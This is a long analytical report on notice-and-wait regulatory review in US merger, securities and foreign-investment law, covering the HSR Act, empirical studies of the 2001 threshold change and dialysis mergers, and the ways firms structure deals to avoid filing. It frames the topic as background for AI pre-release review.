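# What notice-and-wait review without a veto does to firm behavior, and what it implies for AI pre-release review

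## What notice-and-wait review is and who can say no

Notice-and-wait review requires a firm to tell a public authority what it plans to do and then wait a set time before doing it. Legislatures tend to use it where an act is hard to undo, such as a merger, or where outsiders need time to study an offer, such as a sale of new shares. It falls between licensing, where the firm may not act until an official agrees, and ordinary liability, where the firm acts when it likes and answers for any harm afterwards. In its pure form, notice-and-wait review would give officials only information and time, and the firm could go ahead after the wait even if they objected.

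There is an old question in merger control and securities law about whether notice-and-wait review without a veto changes what firms do. The question has also applied to AI since 2026, when the United States set up a review of advanced models before their release. Experience does not easily answer it, because in the main US regimes somebody can stop the firm. When a firm drops or alters a plan, it may be responding to the wait or to the risk of being blocked.

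### The terms, with a tree

Suppose a town makes homeowners give 14 days' notice before they cut down any tree with a trunk thicker than 12 inches. The 14 days are the review window, and 12 inches is the threshold. If the town's tree officer does nothing, the homeowner may start cutting on day 15, so the default at expiry is permission. The officer has no power to forbid the work, which would be a blocking right, or veto.

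A neighbor who believes the tree stands on the other side of the property line can still ask a court to halt the work, or sue for damages later. Such a lawsuit is a backstop, meaning a power outside the review that someone can use against the notified act. If the only tree surgeon in town refuses to start until the officer has replied, the officer holds an effective veto. The officer has no legal right to block the work, but can keep the tree standing by not answering the letter. Some homeowners never plan to cut anything because they expect a fight with the neighbor. This effect, deterrence, is much harder to measure than refusals or withdrawals because the town has no record of those homeowners.

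### Four US regimes

The United States has long used notice-and-wait rules in four fields. The rules differ most in what happens when the waiting period ends and in who can stop the proposed action.

| Regime | What triggers notice | How long the wait is | What happens at expiry | Who can stop the act, and by what step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers (HSR Act) | A deal above a size threshold, $133.9 million in 2026, subject to exemptions and, for mid-sized deals, a test of the parties' size | 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer; longer if the agency asks for more information | The parties may close; the agencies may still sue later | A federal court, by injunction, if an antitrust agency asks for one |
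| New securities (Securities Act) | A registration statement, the disclosure document a company files before a public sale | 20 days from filing; an amendment normally restarts the count | The statement takes effect and sales may begin, unless the company has switched off the automatic clock | The SEC, by a refusal order or stop order over faulty disclosure; in practice also by declining to speed up a filing |
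| Foreign investment (CFIUS) | Mostly the parties' own choice; compulsory for some deals involving foreign governments or critical technologies | 30 days for a short declaration; for a full notice, 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation and 15 for the President | No automatic clearance; an uncleared deal stays open to later review | The President, by order; the Committee may suspend a deal during its review |
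| Exports | A listed item or destination, or an "is informed" letter telling one exporter that it now needs a licence | Varies with the licence or exception | Where the rules demand a licence, silence permits nothing; where they ask only for notice, the exporter may generally ship if officials do not object | The Commerce Department, by refusing a licence or by newly requiring one |

Merger review comes closest to pure notice-and-wait review without a veto. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, as it stands in the U.S. Code, bars the parties from closing until the waiting period ends. The two antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but the Act does not let them refuse the merger. According to the FTC, the parties can close at the end of the period unless the agency obtains a court order.

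The backstop is strong, however, and Congress created the waiting period to support it. Before 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), enforcers often learned of a merger only after it had closed, and they likened breaking up the combined company to "trying to unscramble an omelet." The waiting period gave them time to go to court while the companies were still separate. The agencies can still sue at any time after it ends. The FTC also notes that some parties abandon a deal once they learn that a challenge is likely. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing the agency's warning in such a case from a veto.

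On paper, the securities rule has the firmest default of the four. Under section 8 of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing without any action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After notice and a hearing, the SEC can issue an order blocking or suspending the statement if its disclosure is incomplete or untrue in some material respect, but not merely because the investment is poor.

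In practice, a company may add a "delaying amendment," a clause that stops its registration statement from taking effect automatically, and then ask the SEC to declare the statement effective on a date that suits the market. This voluntarily gives the SEC an effective veto, because the statement now needs its approval. The SEC describes this route in a rule notice in the Federal Register (2025), and its regulations, in the online eCFR, list grounds on which it may decline the request, including a prospectus that makes no real effort to be concise and readable. Stock exchanges can add another veto by refusing to list a company. Writing after the 2025 government shutdown, Lynn (2025), in *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance*, expected exchanges to make companies going public resolve all staff comments before listing, even where the law would let the filing take effect automatically.

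Foreign-investment review is far from the pure case of notice and wait without a veto. Under its statute in the U.S. Code, the President may suspend or prohibit a deal that threatens national security, and no court may review that decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which conducts the review, may itself suspend a deal while it investigates. CFIUS describes filing as largely voluntary. Firms file to get a safe harbor, because once the Committee has finished with a deal, it can reopen the matter only in narrow circumstances. Much of the reason to give notice therefore comes from the veto. Export control is even further from the pure case, because it ordinarily works by licence, and notice followed by a wait is an exception.

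Under the merger rules, the agency must persuade a judge to block a deal. The SEC can formally refuse only over faulty disclosure, while the President can block an entire deal and the Commerce Department routinely says no. Any change in firms' conduct under these regimes results from both the waiting period and the power to say no, so none of the four is a clean test of review without a veto.

### How a window could work without a veto

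Notice works most directly by showing a plan to someone who can sue while a lawsuit can still help. The economist Thomas Wollmann stresses that the HSR Act "does not affect legality, only reportability" (Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*). An illegal merger is just as illegal below the reporting threshold, but officials are less likely to notice it. Lawyers take this into account when they advise clients. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) quotes practitioners who speak of "detection risk" and warn that a press release or newspaper article can alert the agencies to a deal that needed no filing.

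The same two economists studied visibility without a waiting period. Securities law makes a listed US company report an acquisition promptly after closing if the deal is worth at least 10% of the buyer's assets. Barrios and Wollmann compared deals from 2002 to 2016 just above and just below that line, leaving out those large enough to need a merger notice. At the line, the share of deals with a public report rose by 34%, and the share that joined two firms in the same industry fell by 11%. The drop in same-industry deals disappeared among deals the agencies already knew about through merger notices. The reporting rule imposes no delay and gives nobody new power to block a deal, so the most likely explanation is that some buyers avoided rivals when they could not buy them quietly. The estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it applies only to deals near the 10% line. It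 also doesn't show the effect of visibility without a backstop, because the agencies could have sued in every case.

Delay burdens a firm even without a lawsuit. A buyer that waits 30 days loses 30 days of the merger's expected benefits, and its managers spend part of that time on lawyers. In the Federal Register notice, the SEC says that interrupting an offering can worsen the financing terms, reduce the amount raised, or make the sale fail altogether. The burden depends on how urgent a plan is rather than how harmful it is, so delay may hurt a harmless deal more than a harmful one.

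Registration statements are public, but merger and CFIUS filings are confidential by statute, so competitors cannot read them. According to Collins's Georgetown course notes (2026), *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, the most important parts of a merger filing are the internal studies of markets and competitors written for the firm's officers and directors. But the confidentiality rule has an exception for legal proceedings, so the government can use a memo boasting of a weakened rival in its case. A firm that leaves out these internal studies may learn that its waiting period never began.

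A waiting period also gives officials and firms time to bargain. The CFIUS statute lets the Committee negotiate conditions that reduce a security risk, and lets the parties propose a restructured deal during the review. Merger parties can sell off a line of business to settle an agency's concern. Officials need something to offer in these talks, most obviously a promise not to sue. They may also be able to offer a shorter wait. The antitrust agencies can end a merger wait early, though they stopped doing so in February 2021 and seem to have resumed only in March 2025. An authority with no backstop, such as the power to sue, and no control over timing would have little to offer.

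Finally, the duty to file may make a firm examine its own plan. Somebody has to collect the facts, and under the CFIUS statute the chief executive or a designee must certify that they are accurate and complete, subject to the federal law on false statements. A problem found at that stage may end the plan before any official hears of it. This effect is plausible but very hard to document, for the same reason that deterrence is. A longer form does not obviously lead to more self-examination. The FTC adopted an expanded merger form in 2024 and estimated that it would raise average preparation time from 37 hours to 68. The Congressional Research Service reports that a federal court struck the form down in February 2026, after finding that the FTC had not identified any illegal merger in 46 years that the additional questions would have prevented. The ruling concerned only those additions and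 did not affect the basic duty to notify.

### A rule for when a firm goes ahead

A simple inequality puts these costs on one scale. A firm goes ahead if

B > pL + cT + D

where B is what it expects to gain from the plan, p is the chance that someone challenges it, and L is the loss if that happens, including the forgone gain. The wait costs c per day and lasts T days, and D is the cost of what the firm must disclose. Collins teaches law students a similar breakdown, separating the risk of an inquiry from the costs of delay, management distraction, legal defense and remedies.

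The figures in this example are invented to show how the terms interact. A plan is worth $10 million to the firm, and a challenge would cost it $60 million. The wait is 30 days, each day of waiting costs $50,000, and disclosure costs nothing. Notice raises the chance of a challenge from 2% to 20%.

| Case | Expected loss from a challenge (pL) | Cost of waiting (cT) | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
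| Notice, wait and backstop | 0.2 × $60m = $12m | $0.05m × 30 = $1.5m | $13.5m | Firm drops the plan |
| Backstop, no notice | 0.02 × $60m = $1.2m | none | $1.2m | Firm proceeds |
| Notice and wait, no backstop | none | $0.05m × 30 = $1.5m | $1.5m | Firm proceeds |

Neither the lawsuit nor the wait would stop this firm alone, because the lawsuit is too unlikely and the wait costs too little. Together they stop it by a margin of $3.5 million. When a backstop exists, notice adds $12.3 million, of which $10.8 million comes from the higher chance of a challenge and $1.5 million from delay. Without the backstop, notice adds only the $1.5 million. The window therefore has no fixed share of the effect, since most of what it adds in this example comes from making a challenge more likely, which matters only if there is a backstop.

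On the same figures, with no backstop, the wait would have to last more than 200 days before its cost exceeded the gain. The planned wait is only 30 days, but reviews do not always end on schedule. Collins reproduces figures from the law firm Dechert in which significant US merger investigations from 2021 to 2024 averaged 11.3 months from announcement to conclusion. At $50,000 a day, a wait that long would cost about $17 million, more than enough to make the firm drop the plan. An authority that can extend the wait may therefore hold an effective veto, whatever its formal powers. Disclosure could have the same effect. With a 30-day wait and no backstop, the firm would drop the plan if the information it had to reveal were worth more than $8.5 million to it.

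Firms can also change their plans instead of going ahead unchanged or giving up. Suppose this firm can cut the chance of a challenge from 20% to 5% by selling a small division, at a cost of $3 million. Its gain falls to $7 million and its costs fall to $4.5 million ($3 million in expected loss and $1.5 million in delay), so it proceeds with the changed plan. A count of abandoned plans would not include this change.

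The rule assumes that a firm weighs an uncertain loss at its average value, and it ignores filing fees, which run from $35,000 to $2.46 million for mergers in 2026. More important, p is a belief held by managers and their lawyers, and no statute sets it. *How to Get Away with Merger*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of research on US dialysis clinics, supports the direction of the assumed change. It reports that mergers exempt from notice almost completely escaped enforcement, while the agencies policed the reported ones effectively. But a 20% chance of a challenge fits only a plan with a visible problem. It would badly overstate the danger for an ordinary plan, since 92% of notified deals prompt no investigation or further request, according to the court that struck down the expanded form.

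### Comparisons that can separate the window from the power

Since no regime is pure, researchers have to look for occasions on which one part of the arrangement changed and the rest stayed put.

In 2001, Congress raised the merger notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. Thousands of deals no longer required notice, but the law on which mergers are illegal did not change and the agencies could still sue. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses this change to study what firms did once they no longer had to notify the government. In the inequality, L stayed the same, p fell, and the waiting cost disappeared. The comparison therefore measures what notice-and-wait review adds when agencies can already sue, and it cannot show what the review would do without that power.

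Merger activity rises and falls with the economy, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead. Wollmann instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which follows two groups and measures whether the gap between them changed. Say that mergers between direct competitors rise from 100 a year to 130 after the reform, and that other mergers of the same size rise from 100 to 110 (invented numbers again). General conditions account for 10 of the extra 30, and the remaining 20 is the estimated effect of ending notice. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Wollmann could check that against larger deals, which needed notice both before and after the reform. If mergers between competitors had jumped there as well, something other than the reform would have been affecting them. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* applies the same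 logic to whole industries, comparing those more and less exposed to the change. Both comparisons measure what firms did, and Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, argues that more mergers do not by themselves establish harm to competition.

A government shutdown provides a very different test, because the waiting period can run while no staff are available to review filings. Companies filed over 900 registration statements during the 2025 shutdown, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025) quotes SEC staff guidance that staff were "not available to review or accelerate" filings. A registration statement without the delaying amendment could still take effect after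 20 days. If disclosure in those filings were as careful as usual, staff review would seem to matter less than the waiting period and the threat of liability.

The test has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to use the automatic route, and the ones in a hurry may differ from the rest. As Lynn notes, companies also remained liable for false statements throughout, so they were still legally accountable even without a reviewer. Foreign-investment review offers no matching case because all its statutory deadlines stop when government funding lapses.

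The most informative comparison would be between two groups of similar firms that face the same notice and the same wait, when only one group's reviewer can refuse. Any difference in conduct would measure the effect of the veto, and any change the groups shared would be due to the rest of the arrangement. Such pairs are rare because legislatures grant vetoes where they fear the worst outcomes, so the plans that face a veto tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Comparing CFIUS with merger review would have this problem, and a large foreign takeover may have to pass through both at once.

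Thresholds also give researchers a way to measure how strongly firms want to avoid review. If firms dislike giving notice, some will shrink or restructure their deals to stay just below the threshold, and a chart of deals by size will show a pile-up under it and a gap above it. Economists call this bunching. Merger rules suit the method well because the FTC resets the threshold every year, as *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes. A pile-up caused by avoidance should move with the threshold, while one caused by a preference for round numbers should stay where it is. Bunching shows how much firms will give up to avoid exposure, delay and disclosure together, but not which of these they were avoiding, because a firm that fears a lawsuit and a firm that cannot spare 30 days would both keep their deals below the threshold.

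## What happened to mergers when notice was no longer required

The 2001 exemption ended advance notice for thousands of smaller deals. Congress had required that notice 25 years earlier because officials kept learning about mergers too late. The Clayton Act already prohibited mergers that would substantially lessen competition, but it did not require firms to report them. Senator Philip Hart, one of the sponsors for whom the HSR Act is named, complained in 1975 that the FTC and the Justice Department had to find out about mergers from newspapers and the trade press. He warned that if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a deal, they might miss it too.

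According to Microeconomic Insights, some rivals merged quietly and hoped that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Court challenges could last many years. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Wollmann, as quoted by Stapp. Even when an agency proved a merger unlawful, legal principles often kept the court from undoing it, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

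### From filing to court

Under the Act, the buyer and the seller usually each send a form to both agencies, and the 30-day wait begins. Only one agency investigates any given deal, and the two agencies decide which in a step they call clearance. Before the 30 days end, the investigating agency can issue a "second request" for more documents and data. The parties then cannot close the deal until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. They can also agree with the agency to wait longer.

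An agency that still objects when the waiting period expires has to ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the deal while the case is decided. The FTC also has its own administrative judges, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported that in September 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was telling companies not to resist a shift to challenging mergers only in federal court.

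Courts do not always agree with the agency. In 2025, the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves. The court granted an injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC also sued over the purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the court ruled against the agency. The buyer still sold part of its own coatings business after the FTC filed its complaint.

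Very few deals get that far. The annual report covers October 2024 to September 2025.

| Stage, fiscal year 2025 | Number of deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the agencies | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Cleared to one agency for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | about 0.8% |

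The last row is approximate because some actions concern deals reported in an earlier year. Including two deals that nobody had reported under the Act, the agencies took 18 actions. Only five began as contested lawsuits, and another five came with settlement terms already agreed. The parties abandoned four deals and restructured four more after an agency raised concerns. Most of the changes the agencies obtained that year therefore came without a judge's ruling, although every case could have gone to court.

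The year before, the agencies took 32 enforcement actions on nearly the same number of filings (2,031), according to the FTC. Congress had not changed which mergers were illegal. The chance of a challenge, p in the inequality, evidently depends on the enforcers and the deals they review as well as on notice.

Filings have since increased. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, puts the preliminary total for fiscal year 2026 at 2,555. The final figure may be lower, since the preliminary count for 2025 fell by about 4.5% after the agencies checked it. The Congressional Research Service cites an FTC analysis suggesting that only 15% to 20% of US deals are reportable.

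In 2025, a firm that skipped a required notice faced a penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. The Justice Department has sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it altered and withheld documents in some filings and failed to make others. Robinson reports that a proposed $250 million penalty is before the court.

### A longer form that lasted a year

The expanded filing form took effect on February 10, 2025, and is no longer in force. It required merging firms to disclose who could influence the combined company, including minority investors. They had to describe their supply relationships, which can show that a buyer is about to own its competitors' supplier, and their products in development, which may be the only sign that two firms are about to compete. They also had to list certain acquisitions from the previous five years, so that officials could spot a buyer building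 a large company out of small ones.

A federal court in Texas struck down the form on February 12, 2026. It read the HSR Act as requiring the FTC to show that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, which included an estimated $139.3 million a year in extra pay for executives and lawyers. The appeals court refused to keep the form in effect during the FTC's appeal, and later paused the appeal until December 31, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Firms now use the old form, although the agencies still accept the new one. The agencies told the court that they hoped to propose a replacement by the end of the year, and Gibson Dunn, in *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, expects it to build on the 2024 version. The agencies do not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

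The form was used only briefly, but filings from around that time give a rough indication of how firms respond when notice becomes more burdensome and nothing else changes. The agencies counted 213 reported deals in February 2025, up from 139 in February 2024. In March the count dropped to 75, the lowest for any March in the ten years covered. By July it had recovered, and the total for the year was only about 1% below the previous year's. Firms seem to have rushed to file on the old form and then carried on merging. Other things may have depressed dealmaking that spring, and annual totals are too coarse to show a handful of abandoned plans, but there is no sign that the extra disclosure stopped many mergers.

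### The 2001 exemption

The 2001 amendment is a much better test, because it removed the duty to notify entirely for one group of deals and kept it for another. It changed nothing else of importance. Wollmann (2018) points out in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* that Congress confined the amendment to the HSR Act, which governs reporting. The rule on which mergers are illegal is in a different section of the Clayton Act. The amendment did raise filing fees for deals of $50 million or more, but by no more than 0.16% of a deal's value. It also let the reporting threshold rise with national income from 2005, and Wollmann adjusted the data for that.

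The study covers more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Wollmann treated a merger as one between competitors if the buyer and target had the same four-digit government industry code. He left out banks because their mergers face a separate antitrust review regardless of size.

In the invented example given earlier, ending notice appeared to produce 20 extra mergers between competitors. The main estimate adds another step. Suppose that among larger deals, mergers between competitors also rose by 5 more than other mergers did. Larger deals needed notice throughout, so the exemption cannot explain those 5, and subtracting them leaves 15. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares before with after, competitors with other firms, and small deals with large ones. Something other than the exemption could still distort the result, but it would have to affect only competitors,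 only in small deals, and only from 2001.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals immediately fell to almost zero, while investigations of larger deals kept rising and falling with the number of mergers. The count for exempt deals is partly an estimate. The Justice Department publishes figures on its demands for information about unreported deals but the FTC does not, so Wollmann doubled the department's figure. That figure is so low that doubling it makes little difference.

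Firms also changed their behavior. Wollmann estimates that the exemption led to 324 additional mergers between competitors each year, or about 3,240 over the ten years after the amendment. That is equal to nearly a third of all mergers between competitors of that size in the 18-year sample. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reproduces the central chart, in which the lines for mergers between competitors and other mergers diverge sharply after 2001.

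Wollmann tested the result in several ways. The comparison group included enormous deals, such as Exxon's purchase of Mobil, that have little in common with a $30 million acquisition. Dropping every deal above $150 million halved the comparison group but left the estimate nearly unchanged. Leaving out software companies, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt mergers between competitors, also made little difference.

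The first of those checks, which dropped the very large deals, also helps with another possible problem. Buyers might have made the same number of acquisitions as before but chosen targets worth $45 million instead of $60 million to avoid filing. The triple difference would then count each switch twice, once as an extra small deal and once as a missing large one. Such switching should be most common just above the threshold, so dropping the very large deals should make it affect the estimate more. The estimate barely moved, which makes switching an unlikely explanation for most of the increase but doesn't rule it out.

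The pattern also helps separate the effect of a possible lawsuit from the effect of the filing process. Newly exempt deals avoided the form, the $45,000 fee and the wait, whether or not the merging firms competed. If those burdens had been holding deals back, mergers between firms in different industries should have increased too. Stapp, who is skeptical of the paper's broader implications, agrees that nearly all of the increase came from firms in the same industry. Those firms had the most to fear from an antitrust suit, so the expected loss from a challenge (pL) seems to have deterred far more mergers than the cost of waiting (cT). The two effects are not fully separated, since competitors were also more likely to receive a second request and could therefore expect a longer wait.

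### Did the extra mergers do any harm?

Deterring a merger is useful only if the merger would have done harm. Stapp argues that Wollmann's data cannot show such harm. His most concrete objection is that a four-digit industry code usually covers far more than the market in which two firms compete. Two funeral homes in distant states, for example, share a code but don't compete for customers. He cites research by Gregory Werden and Luke Froeb on 80 price-fixing indictments from 1970 to 1980. In 52 of them, the industry in the official code was at least 100 times as large as the market affected by the alleged conspiracy.

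This is a serious problem for any claim about prices, but less so for the claim about deterrence. If many of the mergers labeled as between competitors involved firms that never competed in the same market, those firms had little reason to fear the agencies or react to the exemption. Including them should make the measured response smaller. Relative to their numbers, real competitors may have responded more strongly than the full group, whose measured response was 324 mergers.

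Stapp's second point is that a merger between competitors can also be good for customers, for instance by cutting costs. Some firms may have held back from harmless mergers before 2001 because they feared a mistaken challenge. Wollmann accepts that the study cannot settle this, because it does not compare the harm from the additional mergers with the savings from fewer filings, or with the other cases that officials could pursue once they had fewer forms to read. He estimates the sales of the companies acquired in the additional mergers at $53.0 billion or $60.6 billion over ten years, depending on the method, but these figures do not measure whether anyone was worse off.

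The government rarely blocks a merger. Stapp quotes Wollmann's own averages of 13 blocked mergers a year before the amendment and 9 a year afterwards, in a sample with more than 3,000 mergers a year. These numbers are too low to show whether the exemption reduced the number of blocked deals. Wollmann answers that most challenged mergers are restructured rather than abandoned, and the 2025 figures support this. Blocked deals could be rare because the threat of being blocked works or because there are few harmful mergers to block, so the count does not favor either side.

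The agencies investigate some small mergers when firms report them. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), they investigated about 8.4% of the mergers reported in 2020 that were within $50 million above the threshold. The rate for all reported mergers that year was roughly 10%. Some mergers just below the threshold probably raise concerns too. However, an investigation is not a finding of harm, and most investigations end without any action.

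### The dialysis study

Wollmann's later study of US dialysis clinics avoids the two main weaknesses of the earlier one. People with kidney failure need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so the market is local and easy to map. Medicare sets most prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly through quality. If a merger weakens competition, the damage should appear in patients' health.

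About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, around half of them in deals that required notice. The FTC prevented about 300 of these acquisitions, typically by making the buyer sell clinics in places where it would otherwise have dominated.

Wollmann calculated how much each acquisition would concentrate the local market, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A merger raises this standard measure by twice the product of the merging firms' market shares. If two of ten equal-sized clinics merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points. If two of three merge, it rises by about 2,200. In deals that required notice, the FTC almost never intervened when the increase was small, but it forced a sale in nearly 90% of cases when the increase was very large. In exempt deals, it almost never intervened, even when the merger left patients with a single provider. Allowing for other differences,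 exemption cut the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

Patients did worse after the exempt mergers that most increased market concentration. Survival fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalized rose by 4 points, from 64%. Both measures account for how ill patients were to begin with, and had been steady before the acquisitions.

A large chain may change how every clinic it buys is run, whether or not it already owns another one nearby. Wollmann's design allows for much of this by comparing acquisitions that raised local concentration sharply with acquisitions that barely changed it, separately for exempt and reportable deals. A chain's general habits should appear in all of these groups. The study also fits earlier work by David Cutler, Leemore Dafny and Christopher Ody on mergers between national chains, which were big enough to require notice. They found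 no relationship between predicted concentration and quality in those mergers, as one would expect if the FTC had already forced the sale of the clinics that would have caused trouble.

The last part of the study simulates what would have happened if every dialysis merger had required notice. Wollmann built a model of how patients choose clinics, how clinics set quality, and how the FTC responds to mergers. He then applied the enforcement rates for reportable deals to the exempt ones. In the simulation, the FTC blocks many harmful acquisitions, buyers stop attempting others, and more patients survive. Wollmann estimates the benefits at about $2.1 billion and the extra cost to the government at $10 million.

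The ratio of about 200 to 1 is less certain than the enforcement gap it is based on, because it depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of life and leaves out the merging firms' filing costs. Wollmann suggests that a short form for small deals would keep those costs down. He also expects similar results in many other industries. That seems plausible for businesses with small local markets, such as funeral homes or veterinary clinics, but less so for industries whose small companies compete nationally with dozens of others, where most of the new filings would be for harmless deals.

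### Evidence from Canada

The dialysis results are hard to reconcile with an older study that found very few harmful mergers for merger control to deter. *Mergers and the Value of Antitrust Deterrence* (Eckbo, 1992) compared the United States with Canada, where the law barely restricted mergers between competitors until the mid-1980s. If US law had been preventing harmful mergers, Canada should have had many of them.

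Eckbo used share prices to look for mergers that reduced competition. When a merger makes it easier for an industry to raise prices, the other firms in the industry benefit too, because they can also charge more. Investors should therefore bid up the rivals' shares when the merger is announced, most strongly for the mergers that increase concentration most. Eckbo found no such pattern in Canada or the United States. He concluded that the Canadian mergers showed little sign of the harm that US law was supposed to deter.

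The comparison is a clever way to study what firms do when they have almost nothing to fear, a question Wollmann's 2019 paper leaves open. But only listed companies have share prices, and those prices will hardly react to a merger that affects one town. The most damaging dialysis deals were far too small to affect share prices noticeably. Rivals' shares can also fall because a merger makes the combined firm more efficient and takes business from them, which could hide a gain from higher prices.

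Eckbo also tested the effect of merger law as a whole rather than the effect of notice. The United States and Canada differed in which mergers were illegal and how hard the government fought them, among other parts of merger law, and much of the US evidence predates the HSR waiting period. His study is therefore about whether the threat of enforcement had harmful mergers to deter, while the 2001 study is about whether firms responded when they no longer had to notify the agencies. Both could be right. US law may have prevented few harmful mergers among large listed companies in the 1960s and 1970s, while small local firms after 2001 used an exemption to merge unnoticed.

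The evidence of harm is strong for dialysis, where Wollmann measured local concentration, enforcement and patients' health directly. In the rest of the economy, the extra mergers after 2001 are well established, but their effects on customers are not.

### Notice backed by a lawsuit

The uncertainty about harm matters more for where Congress should set the threshold than for whether a review window changes conduct. There is good evidence from 2001 that firms attempted mergers they would otherwise have avoided once they no longer had to give notice.

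But even after the 2001 change, the agencies could still sue over an exempt merger if they found out about it. Wollmann therefore measured what happened when a lawsuit went from being a real possibility to being very unlikely. No firm in the study had to notify an agency that was unable to sue.

The findings give some reason to think that such a firm would have behaved differently. The response came almost entirely from competitors, who had a lawsuit to fear. Other firms, for whom notice had mostly meant paperwork and a month's delay, showed little response. They provide the closest merger evidence on the effect of notice and a wait alone, but the comparison is imperfect because they had nothing to hide from the agencies. A firm with a harmful plan might still dislike revealing it to officials who had no power to stop it.

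## How firms arrange deals to avoid filing

Firms can avoid giving notice without an exemption from Congress by arranging a deal so that the filing rules don't cover it. US companies have worked around merger law for more than a century. As Barrios and Wollmann recount, the Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements such as price fixing, so rivals merged into single companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 banned acquisitions of competing firms, so companies bought their competitors' assets instead. After Congress closed that gap in 1950, rivals turned to the quiet "midnight mergers" described earlier. The HSR Act largely ended these among large companies, but firms could now avoid filing by keeping deals below its dollar threshold.

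### Ways to stay below the threshold

Suppose a buyer and the founder of a private company agree that the company is worth $138 million, about $4 million above the 2026 threshold. They could set the price at $133 million and make up the difference with a well-paid job for the founder. Or the buyer could pay $125 million at closing and the rest only if the company meets its sales targets. Because nobody knows in advance how much this later payment, called an earnout, will be, the buyer has to estimate the deal's value, and a low estimate can keep it below the threshold. The company could also use some of its cash to pay the founder a special dividend before the sale, which would lower the price.

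Wollmann notes that when the FTC studied unreported acquisitions by the five largest US technology companies, it found some that would have required notice if the thresholds had counted debt, deferred compensation and milestone payments.

Buying the company in stages is less useful for avoiding a filing. Aggarwal and Baxamusa point out in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* that the agencies add the shares a buyer already holds to those it is about to acquire. Two purchases of $69 million each would count as one of $138 million.

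Some deals need no filing because some of the target's assets don't appear on its balance sheet. In 2026, a deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million needs notice only if the parties are large enough, according to PYMNTS. Part of that test depends on the target's assets, and balance sheets usually leave out patents and software that a company developed itself. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) estimates that counting such assets would add about 263 reported deals a year, more than half of them between competitors. Many of these buyers may not be arranging their deals to avoid filing, since the test already exempts them.

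Private-equity firms benefit from the definition of control. The size test applies to whoever controls the buyer, and for a partnership that means someone with a right to at least half of its profits, or half of its assets if it closes. A private-equity firm usually has no such right in the funds it manages, because most of the profits go to outside investors. Each fund can therefore count as a separate buyer. A new fund with few assets may be too small to trigger notice, even if the firm already owns the target's competitors through other funds. In *Misaligned Measures of Control*, Asil, Barrios and Wollmann (2023) call this a loophole. Wollmann says it leaves acquisitions backed by private equity with especially low notification requirements. The expanded filing form would have shown officials more of these connections, but only in deals that firms had to report.

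A buyer may get much of what it wants without acquiring a company. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of the AI chipmaker Groq and agreed to hire its key employees. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the companies apparently made no filing because the deal took this form.

### The rule against avoidance

Under section 801.90 of the federal merger rules, officials must ignore such arrangements if their purpose is to avoid filing. The duty to file depends on "the substance of the transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010). The FTC applies the rule even when an arrangement only delays a filing, as it said after bringing a case against Canon and Toshiba. In 2020, FTC staff withdrew 2003 guidance under which a special dividend could never count as an avoidance device.

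The rule works better against a disguised price than against one that is genuinely lower. If the buyer pays $133 million and gives the founder another $5 million through a side agreement, the deal is in substance worth $138 million. If the founder instead accepts a lower price in return for keeping a job, officials may find it hard to show that the purpose was to avoid filing. They also have to learn about the deal without a filing.

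### Deals just below the line

Firms do seem to arrange deals to avoid filing. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found about 40% more US mergers just below the notification threshold than the pattern of other deal sizes suggested.

In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three researchers describe several checks using deals from 2001 to 2019. The excess moved with the threshold each year, as it would if firms were avoiding filing. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, which was not yet in force, or among hotel and real-estate deals, which are always exempt.

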